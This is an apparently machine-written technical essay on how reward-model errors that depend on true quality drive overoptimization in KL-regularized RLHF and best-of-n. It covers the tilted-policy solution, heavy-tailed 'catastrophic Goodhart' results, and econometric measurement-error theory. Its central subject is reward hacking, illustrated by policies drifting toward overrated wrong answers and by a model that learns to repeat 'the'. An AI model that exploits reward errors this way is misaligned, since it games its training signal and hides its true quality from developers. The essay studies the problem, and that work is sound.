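# Reward model error that correlates with true quality, and what it does to KL-regularized RLHF

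## Reward, true quality and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a numerical score, to people's judgments, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The score is a proxy for the output's true quality, which developers want but nobody can observe at the scale of training. Every reward model makes errors, and the errors are often related to quality, as when judges favor a confident answer that is wrong. The KL penalty, a penalty for moving away from the original model, limits how far training can exploit those errors. The protection it gives depends on how the errors relate to quality.

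### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the RLHF pipeline, which begins with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on good demonstrations. This model is the reference policy. (A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.) The reference policy generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists AI judges and programs that check answers automatically as sources of feedback.

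Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset of such choices. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The second answer won. It was more accurate, but also much longer and more careful in tone, so a single comparison cannot show which of these properties led to the choice.

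To turn many choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers' rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, it wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

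The proxy reward R is the score that the reward model gives an output. The true utility V is how good the output is by the standard the designer cares about. The error X is R − V. This subtraction makes sense only if V and R have the same units, so we can think of V as the score we would infer from a faultless judge's choices.

### The penalty and its optimum

The last phase trains a new policy π, starting from the reference policy π₀, to maximize

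(average R under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence of π from the reference policy π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that π₀ rarely produces. Moving all the probability onto an output that π₀ produces once in a thousand tries gives a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9. The weight β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Its inverse, t = 1/β, measures optimization pressure, since a smaller β means that training optimizes more strongly for reward.

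The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, whose outputs resemble those the reward model was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to keep training in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate. It also preserves variety, since an unpenalized policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, regard limiting the effect of the reward model's errors as the penalty's main purpose.

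The objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

πₜ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(tR(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(tR(y)) over all outputs.

In words, multiply each output's reference probability by exp(tR) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof in Rafailov and colleagues comes down to a rearrangement. For any policy π,

(average R under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖πₜ).

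The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals πₜ and negative otherwise, because KL divergence is never negative. So πₜ is the only best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy usually gives a brief correct answer, often a fuller correct one, and once in fifty tries a confident wrong one that the reward model scores far too high. The last four columns show each answer's probability as optimization pressure increases.

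| Answer | V | X | R | Reference (t = 0) | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60.0% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Full, correct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 38.0% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Confident, wrong | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.0% | 8.3% | 24.3% | 49.5% |
| Average R | | | | 1.42 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 2.46 |
| Average V | | | | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| KL from reference | | | | 0 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 1.58 |

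For t = 1, the weights are 0.60 · e = 1.63, 0.38 · e² = 2.81 and 0.02 · e³ = 0.40, which sum to 4.84. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the column.

Average reward rises throughout the table. Average quality rises at first, because the fuller correct answer becomes more common relative to the brief one, and then falls below its starting point as the wrong answer comes to dominate. The range in which more optimization of R lowers V is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models by using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, and plotted the scores from both models against KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and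 also describes true performance that can level off or decline past some KL budget.

The formula describes an ideal that training only approximates. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that recent pipelines often use related algorithms that compare groups of sampled answers. The effect of the exponential is also easy to underestimate, because the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(t × their reward gap). With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, t is 10, and a gap of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about reward errors, which can look minor when one fits the reward model but become large once a policy optimizes against it.

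### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a second common way to apply the same pressure, and it doesn't require training the policy. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) treats the choice between RLHF and best-of-n as a question of where preferences should enter. RLHF builds one set of preferences into the generator, while best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged and applies preferences at the point of use.

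Best-of-n also reweights the reference policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that, ties aside, it multiplies each output's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the share of reference outputs that score no higher. So best-of-n uses only the ranking of rewards, whereas the tilted policy also uses the size of the gaps between them. On the three answers above, average V is 1.72 for best-of-4, 1.45 for best-of-16 and 0.55 for best-of-64. It peaks higher than in the table but still falls eventually, because a large enough sample almost always contains the overrated answer.

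Researchers often compare the two methods on one KL axis, taking the divergence of best-of-n to be log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 in the example, the bound is 0.64 and the exact divergence is 0.49. The bound is close when every individual output is very unlikely, as with long texts, and can be much too high when a few answers carry most of the probability.

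### Correlated, dependent, biased

People say that a faulty reward model is biased, that its errors are correlated with quality, or that its errors depend on quality, often without distinguishing the three. Econometricians classify measurement error more finely and distinguish between them.

A reward model is biased on average if its error X has a nonzero mean, whether or not X is related to V. For example, a model that scores every answer five points too high is biased, but its error is independent of V.

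Correlation concerns whether X and V tend to move together along a straight line. Their covariance is

Cov(V, X) = E[VX] − E[V] · E[X],

and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. For the three answers under the reference policy, E[VX] is zero, because V is zero wherever X is not. The covariance is therefore −1.36 × 0.06, or about −0.08, and the correlation is −0.37. Correlation does not require bias. A judge who marks good answers one point too low and an equal number of poor answers one point too high has an average error of exactly zero.

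Dependence is the broadest of the three. X depends on V if anything about the distribution of X, including its spread, changes with V. Correlated variables are always dependent, but dependent variables can be uncorrelated, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this difference matters a great deal. In their example, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error X averages zero at every level of quality V, so it has no bias and no correlation with V.

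If we keep only outputs whose reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them will be middling outputs with a large positive error, because large values of X are far more common than equally large values of V. As the threshold rises, the average V of the remaining outputs levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, because a higher V still helps an output exceed the threshold. The tilted policy has the same limit. If the errors had the same variance but were independent of V, the average would keep rising. Both reward models would pass a check for bias and correlation.

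### What cancels within a prompt

An error that adds the same constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the tilted policy or best-of-n. In the tilted policy, each weight exp(tR) and the sum Z are multiplied by the same factor exp(tc), which cancels. Best-of-n does not change because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. They also prove that such constants leave Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so they can't be inferred from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model overrates every answer to an easy question by ten points, the error affects neither its fit to the comparison data nor the optimal policy. Average bias alone is therefore harmless here, and only differences in error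 between answers to the same prompt can affect the optimum.

This means a correlation computed over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each. On the easy prompt, the answers have true utilities 8 and 9, and the reward model scores them 9 and 8. On the hard prompt, the utilities are 2 and 3, and the scores are 3 and 2. Across all four answers, reward correlates with quality at 0.95. Within each prompt, however, the correlation is −1, so any optimization for reward makes the answers worse. The error's correlation with quality is misleading in the same way, at −0.16 across all four answers but −1 within each prompt.

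Real judges show a less extreme version of this gap. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Selection cannot use variance between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. Part of the shortfall came from coarse scoring, since the judge used only about twenty distinct scores and tied on two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg had it compare answers head to head, in an easier test with two candidates, the share captured rose from 21% to 61%. Landesberg did not train a policy,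 but prompt-level offsets cancel in policy training just as they do in selection by a fixed judge.

So the covariance to look at is the one among reference outputs for a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues give the exact link. Writing Cov₀ for covariance under the reference policy, their identity for any bounded property of the output, applied to V, becomes

(average V under πₜ) − (average V under π₀) = Cov₀(V, exp(tR)) / Z.

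When t is small, the right-hand side is approximately t · Cov₀(V, R). Since R = V + X, that equals

t · [Var₀(V) + Cov₀(V, X)].

The variance of V can never be negative, so the first term always favors improvement. The second can add to it or cancel it, depending on how the error relates to quality. The approximation holds only under weak optimization pressure. In the table above, it correctly predicts the early rise in V but not the later fall. The most reassuring theorems about KL-regularized training avoid the difficulty by assuming that X is independent of V, but Kwa and colleagues write that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice".

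## What KL-regularized training guarantees when the error is independent

Suppose the error X is independent of the true utility V among the reference policy's outputs for a prompt. This is a strong assumption, but it gives a benchmark for measuring the harm from other kinds of error.

### Why independent error leaves quality alone

Since R = V + X, the weight that training puts on an output splits into two factors:

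exp(tR) = exp(tV) · exp(tX).

Under independence, the reference probability of drawing quality v together with error x also splits, into p(v) · q(x). The tilted policy therefore produces the pair with probability

[p(v) · exp(tv) / Z_V] · [q(x) · exp(tx) / Z_X],

where Z_V and Z_X are the reference averages of exp(tV) and exp(tX). The first bracket does not involve the error at all. It is the distribution of V that we would get by training on V itself with the same β. So at a given β, a reward model with independent error produces exactly the same quality as a perfect one, provided that Z_X is finite.

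When the error is independent, the exact optimum also never shows overoptimization. Average V changes with t at a rate equal to the variance of V under the tilted policy, which is never negative.

The error increases the KL divergence from the reference policy without changing how much V improves. This divergence is the sum of the KL from tilting V and the KL from tilting X. Let V and X both be standard normal, and let β = 0.5, so t = 2. With a perfect reward, tilting V by exp(2v) raises its mean from 0 to 2, at a KL of t²/2 = 2 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). With the error, the mean of V still rises by 2, but the mean of X also rises by 2, and the total KL is 4 nats. If the error's standard deviation were 3, the mean of V would again rise by 2, but the total KL would be 20 nats.

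The extra divergence gives up some of the accuracy and variety that the penalty protects. It also matters to anyone who fixes a KL budget in place of β. For normal V and X and a budget of K nats, the gain in V is

ρ · (standard deviation of V) · √(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between V and R. At 4 nats the gain is 2.83 with a perfect reward and 2 with the error. Aouad and colleagues prove that when true reward is normal, no policy can gain more than its standard deviation times √(2K), which is the formula with ρ = 1. They point out that this square root matches the early rise that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in gold scores. Independent normal error makes that rise less steep but can't produce the decline that followed.

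### Light tails

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that the optimal policy's average V grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and R has a continuous distribution.

The factorization gives a short proof. For any quality level c, the tilt multiplies the probability of each output with V above c + 1 by at least e^t times the factor it applies to any output with V below c. As t grows, the share of outputs with V below c goes to zero, so average V eventually reaches c, no matter how high c is.

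The theorem's statement omits independence, although the heading above it includes the condition and, according to section 5.2 of the paper, the result requires it. The claim is false without independence. The earlier example with noisy middling outputs meets every stated condition, but its average V levels off at 1.

Exponential tails are a borderline case. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive s, so an exponential distribution counts as light. But if P(X > x) = e^(−λx), the average of exp(tX) is finite only when t < λ, where it equals λ/(λ − t).

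Take λ = 1 and let V be standard normal. At t = 0.5, tilting raises the error's average from 1 to 2 and adds 0.3 nats of KL divergence. At t = 0.9 the average is 10 and the divergence is 6.7 nats, and at t = 0.99 the average is 100 and the divergence is 94 nats. Over the same range of t, the average of V rises only from 0.5 to 0.99. Once β is 1 or less, the objective has no finite optimum, so for any policy there is another that scores higher. A policy with rewards near r has a KL divergence of about λr nats, and so a penalty of about βλr. If βλ is below 1, the reward minus the penalty keeps growing with r. Theorem 4 therefore requires tails lighter than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

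### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

When the error is heavy-tailed, Z_X is infinite at every positive t, so no value of β gives a finite optimum. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, we can find another with a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like.

The construction takes all outputs with reward above a threshold r and raises their total probability to 10/r. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward when r is large. The divergence is roughly (10/r) · log(1/P(R > r)), so its size at large r depends on how quickly log(1/P(R > r)) grows with r. The table gives the exact divergence in nats for three tails.

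| Threshold r | Power law, P(R > r) = 1/r³ | Exponential, P(R > r) = e^(−r) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Under the power law, extreme rewards are common enough that making them slightly more common costs almost nothing.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, a limit on KL also limits its average, and the gain shrinks to zero as KL does. One way to see this is through an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for their square-root bound. For any positive s,

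gain in average R ≤ [KL + log E₀(exp(s(R − E₀R)))] / s,

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. With light tails the logarithm is finite for small s, so the gain is finite too. If s shrinks along with KL, but more slowly, the right-hand side goes to zero.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which choose one token at a time. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on whether its reward exceeds the threshold, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same over texts as over rewards. Since writing a token only appends it to the text, we can turn any distribution over complete texts into next-token probabilities.

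If R is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, there are policies whose reward goes to infinity while their KL goes to zero, and by Theorem 2 their average V can't end up higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people target it. Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume independence.

These theorems prove that such policies exist but don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow during training, in which case V might grow too. If training holds KL at a fixed target, however, they expect almost no increase in V.

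An example with bounded error supports this distinction. It is also more realistic, because a model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its reward can't be truly heavy-tailed. Let V be standard normal, and let one output in a billion, regardless of quality, have an error of 1,000, while the rest have none. Z_X is finite, so the factorization holds. At β = 0.5, V rises by 2 as before, at a KL of 22.7 nats. But if developers hold KL at 4 nats, β has to rise to about 51, and V gains only 0.02, because nearly all of the KL comes from making the one-in-a-billion outputs common. A very long tail can therefore eliminate most of the gain in V at fixed KL even if it has no effect on that gain at fixed β.

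Kwa and colleagues also produced an extreme case by using PPO to train a one-billion-parameter model. They treated a reward model's score as true utility, added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and adjusted β to hold KL near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote the word over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The bonus came from the text itself, so the run doesn't isolate independent error. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result. But clipping takes the most reward away from the best outputs, so it creates an error that depends on quality.

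Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, stretched the tails of an ordinary reward model's scores by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The transformation preserves the ranking of outputs, so it would not have changed best-of-n. They also prove a bound on how far the proxy reward can rise under a Rényi penalty, but the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in V.

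### Selecting outputs above a threshold

We can also optimize by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only outputs whose reward is at least a threshold r. Best-of-n with a large n behaves similarly. The distribution of the kept outputs no longer factors into separate terms for V and X, because whether an output passes depends on both together. Among the kept outputs, the distribution of V is proportional to p(v) · P(X ≥ r − v).

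The result depends on how much an extra point of quality V helps an output pass. Suppose an output needs an error of at least 11 to pass, and one more point of V lowers this to 10. That makes passing about 40,000 times as likely with standard normal error, 2.7 times as likely with exponential error (λ = 1), and 1.33 times as likely with the power law above. If the output needs an error of at least 101 instead, the factor is over 10^43 for normal error, still 2.7 for exponential error, and only 1.03 for the power law.

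Theorems 5 and 6 of Kwa and colleagues both assume that the error X is independent of the true quality V. Theorem 6 covers errors for which P(X > x + 1)/P(X > x) goes to zero as x grows, as it does for normal error. As the threshold rises, quality then becomes decisive in which outputs pass, and their average V goes to infinity if V has no upper limit. Theorem 5 requires X to be heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and V to have a sufficiently lighter tail. In that case, passing a rising threshold comes to depend almost entirely on a huge error, and average V returns to its reference value.

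*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the case where the error is exponential and V is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is high enough, V and R are uncorrelated among the kept outputs, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the average V. If the error has mean 0.2, that average is 0.81, compared with 0.5 under the reference policy.

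*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-n when V is bounded. As n grows, average V approaches the top of its range if the error is normal. If the error is Laplace, a two-sided exponential with scale b, average V levels off at its mean under the reference distribution reweighted by exp(V/b). KL-regularized training has the same ceiling under exponential-type error, and average V at its optimum approaches that ceiling as β falls toward b, where the optimum ceases to exist. With heavy-tailed error, average V under best-of-n returns to the reference average.

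In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that average V clearly declined under Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail. This happened at all six correlations they tested between reward and quality, though the decline was later and smaller at higher correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom the tail is still heavy, but average V was still rising at n = 512. Kwa and colleagues tested n up to 65,536 and saw steady gains with normal error. With log-normal or Student-t error, V peaked in most cases at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000.

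Independent error can therefore cause overoptimization under selection, but it can't push average V below its starting value. At any fixed error, a better output has a higher reward, so any method whose weights increase with reward favors better outputs or, at worst, is neutral. This holds for the tilted policy, best-of-n and threshold selection, regardless of how heavy the tails are.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

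To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures tail heaviness from the largest values in a sample.

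The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked close to normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper gives more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats, so this sequence would not cause catastrophic Goodhart.

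This evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 can't show how rewards behave at the one-in-a-million level, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The Llama sequences began with five random tokens rather than a user's prompt. The study also measured the tail of R, not of X. This is less of a problem under independence, since a heavy upper tail in X would also appear in R, but if X and V are related, their extreme values can offset each other.

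Newer measurements mostly agree with the original result. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines 5,000 scores from the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The distributions were often skewed, but their upper tails were close to a truncated normal. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes an exponential tail as "far heavier than the reward distributions we observe". Zhang and colleagues also write that they had to stretch the scores because common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

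*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) seems to disagree because it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It estimated tails for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. However, it scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Bounded scores can't cause catastrophic Goodhart.

Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text from four language models with a toxicity classifier. The tail index, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential or normal ones, was between 0.9 and 1.2 on the classifier's 0-to-1 scale. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and refitted the extreme tail, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tail had come from the bounded scale. In a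 pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The same problems can affect estimates for reward models. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

Even a reliable estimate of R's tail would leave the main question open. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all in code generation, the top eighth of scores contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. They then tried to predict where a cap on n would help. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than chance, while the correctness of top-scoring answers on separate data predicted it very well.

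The theorems rule out overoptimization if reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models too. They think the more likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

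## How econometrics classifies measurement error

Reward model errors can depend on true quality in several ways, and predicting the damage requires knowing which one applies. Economists encountered the same problem in survey data decades ago. The earnings people report to interviewers differ from their actual earnings, and the difference often varies with how much they earn. The economists' classification of such errors also applies to reward models, with V as the true value, R as the recorded value and X as the error.

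### One error, two slopes

Economists classify measurement errors largely by how they affect the slope of a regression. Regressing an outcome on an explanatory variable means fitting the straight line that best predicts the outcome from that variable. The slope of the line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory variable.

Let W be some other variable, such as an answer's length or whether the user comes back the next day. Suppose quality is the explanatory variable, so we want the slope b of W on V, but we have only R. If the error carries no information of its own about W, we get

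slope of W on R = b · Cov(V, R) / Var(R).

The fraction is the reliability ratio. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) notes that it is also the slope from regressing V on R, so it gives the average difference in true value for a one-point difference in recorded value. For a reward model under very weak optimization, the ratio is the quality gained per point of reward gained, since V rises at the rate Cov₀(V, R) and R at the rate Var₀(R). For the three answers to one prompt in the first section, it starts at 0.67.

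Now suppose quality is the outcome, as when we ask whether longer answers are better. Then

slope of R on W = (slope of V on W) + Cov(X, W) / Var(W).

Here we divide by the variance of W, not of R, so an error unrelated to W does not bias the slope, however large it is. If the error is related to W only through V, the slope we get is the true one multiplied by 1 + δ, where

δ = Cov(V, X) / Var(V)

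is the slope of the error on the truth. The same error can therefore be harmless in one role and harmful in the other.

### Classical error

In a handbook chapter, *Measurement error in survey data*, Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001) describe the assumption behind most discussions of the subject. Classical error is uncorrelated with the true value, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in measuring those. So δ is zero, and

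reliability ratio = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

If V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25, the ratio of V's variance to R's is 0.8, and a regression on R estimates a true slope of 0.5 as 0.4. Economists call this shrinkage attenuation. High values of R tend to include positive errors, so a one-point difference in R corresponds, on average, to less than a one-point difference in V. When R is the outcome, the same error leaves the slope at 0.5 on average and only makes the estimate less precise. An AI judge whose score for the same answer varies at random from run to run makes roughly this kind of error.

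*Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) applies this asymmetry to tests for confounding. Researchers often add a suspected confounder to a regression to see whether it explains away their result. If the confounder is badly measured, adding it removes little of the bias, but the same noise does less damage when the confounder is the outcome instead. The same problem arises in testing a judge for length bias, because controlling for a noisy quality label leaves some differences in true quality, which can look like an effect of length.

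Classical error is a weaker condition than the independence in the previous section. The earlier reward model that was noisy only on middling outputs could have classical error, even though that error is not independent of true quality. The weaker condition is enough for a regression slope, which depends only on variances and covariances, but a trained policy responds to the whole distribution of the error.

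### Mean-reverting error

Some judges avoid the ends of the scale. They give a terrible answer a 4 and an excellent one a 7. We can write such an error as

X = c + δV + noise, with δ between −1 and 0,

where c is a constant and the noise is unrelated to V. The reliability ratio becomes

(1 + δ) · Var(V) / [(1 + δ)² · Var(V) + Var(noise)].

If V has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, as before, setting δ to −0.2 raises the reliability ratio from 0.80 to 0.90. Compressing the scale makes each recorded point represent more true quality, which offsets part of the attenuation. At a noise variance of 0.04, the ratio is 1.18, so the regression overstates the slope. When R is the outcome rather than the regressor, the slope is 20% too small, whereas classical error would not bias it.

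Bound and Krueger looked for this pattern in earnings. The Current Population Survey, an American household survey, asked people in March 1977 and March 1978 what they had earned in the previous calendar year. Bound and Krueger matched household heads' answers to the earnings that employers had reported to Social Security for payroll tax. Of the 27,485 household heads, 2,924 men and 465 women had usable data for both years. The tax records stopped at a ceiling, $16,500 in 1977, and nearly half of the men earned more than that. Bound and Krueger estimated earnings above the ceiling by assuming that reported and true log earnings were jointly normal.

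About one person in eight reported the recorded amount to the dollar, and more than 40% came within 2.5% of it. Among men, however, high earners tended to report too little and low earners too much, and the correlation between the error and true earnings was stronger than −0.40 in both years. Among women, the correlation was close to zero.

| Reliability ratio | Men, if error is classical | Men, allowing mean reversion | Women, if error is classical | Women, allowing mean reversion |
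|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 earnings | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1977 earnings | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Change between the years | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 0.82 and 0.92 for levels and 0.65 and 0.81 for changes, do not account for the mean reversion reported in the paper. For men in 1977, true log earnings had a variance of 0.529, the error had a variance of 0.116, and their covariance was −0.104. Ignoring the covariance, the ratio of the true variance to the total is 0.529/0.645, or 0.82. Including it, the covariance of true and reported earnings is 0.425 and the variance of reported earnings is 0.437, so the ratio is 0.425/0.437, or 0.97. Men's reported earnings were therefore almost as good an explanatory variable as the records.

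Reported earnings look worse as an outcome, since δ is −0.104/0.529, or about −0.20. If the error depended on earnings alone, every estimated effect on earnings would shrink by about a fifth. But when Bound and Krueger regressed the errors directly on education, age and similar traits, they found biases that were small compared with those traits' usual effects. So δ alone doesn't determine the bias in the estimated effect of a particular W.

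Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, had better records for a narrower group. They interviewed 418 workers at one large manufacturer in 1983 and 492 in 1987, and checked the answers against detailed company files. If the errors in annual earnings had been classical, slopes on reported earnings would have been 15% to 30% too small, depending on the year. Because the errors were mean-reverting, the slopes were only 8% to 24% too small. When earnings were the outcome, mean reversion implied that estimated effects would be 10% to 17% too small. These biases are probably larger than they would be in the whole workforce, because the firm paid a narrow range of wages.

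Gottschalk and Huynh (2006), in *Are Earnings Inequality and Mobility Overstated?*, matched a later survey to tax records and found less inequality in the survey than in the records. This finding rules out classical error, which can only add variance. Reports vary less than the truth when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(X)/2. Gottschalk and Huynh also estimated how closely one year's earnings follow the previous year's, and the survey and tax records gave similar answers. Both years' reports contained similar errors, whose effects largely canceled. Similarly, two judges that share a flaw can agree closely, so comparing them won't reveal it.

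All these studies depend on the records being right. Bingley and Martinello (2014), in *Measurement error in income and schooling, and the bias of linear estimators*, matched 1,670 of the 1,707 respondents in the Danish part of a European survey to official registers. Their income data showed the usual negative relation between error and record, but once they allowed for noise in the register, they could no longer reject classical error. If the record is the true value V plus noise, and we estimate the error as the survey report R minus the record, then the noise enters the record with a plus sign and the estimated error with a minus sign, which makes the two look negatively related.

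Human quality labels are noisier than tax records, so the same thing can happen when researchers audit a judge. Suppose V has variance 1, the labels have noise of variance 0.25, and the judge's error is purely classical. The estimated δ is then −0.25/1.25, or −0.2, so the judge wrongly appears to avoid the ends of the scale. Classical label noise does not bias the estimated reliability ratio, because we estimate it by regressing the label on the score. The label is then the outcome, and classical noise in an outcome does not bias a slope.

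Bound and Krueger replied to this objection that noise in the tax records should have produced a negative correlation for women too, and it didn't. This partly answers the objection for their data, but it does not rule out noise in other records.

### Why differences are less reliable than levels

In the table above, changes in earnings are less reliable than earnings in a single year. Let r_V be the correlation between the true values in the two years and r_X the correlation between the errors. If the error is unrelated to the truth and the variances stay the same, the reliability ratio for the change is

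Var(V) · (1 − r_V) / [Var(V) · (1 − r_V) + Var(X) · (1 − r_X)].

For men, r_V was 0.78 and r_X was 0.40. True earnings are stable, so subtracting one year's earnings from the next year's cancels most of their variance. The errors are less stable, so less of their variance cancels, and differencing lowers reliability. It would raise reliability if the errors were more stable than true earnings.

Dividing has the same effect as subtracting, because the log of a ratio is a difference of logs. Bound and colleagues computed hourly pay by dividing reported annual earnings by reported annual hours. Among hourly workers in 1986, error made up 28% of the combined variance of truth and error for earnings, 37% for hours, and 67% for hourly pay. True log earnings and true log hours had a correlation of 0.86, so most of the real variation canceled. Less of the error canceled, because the errors had a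 correlation of only 0.41.

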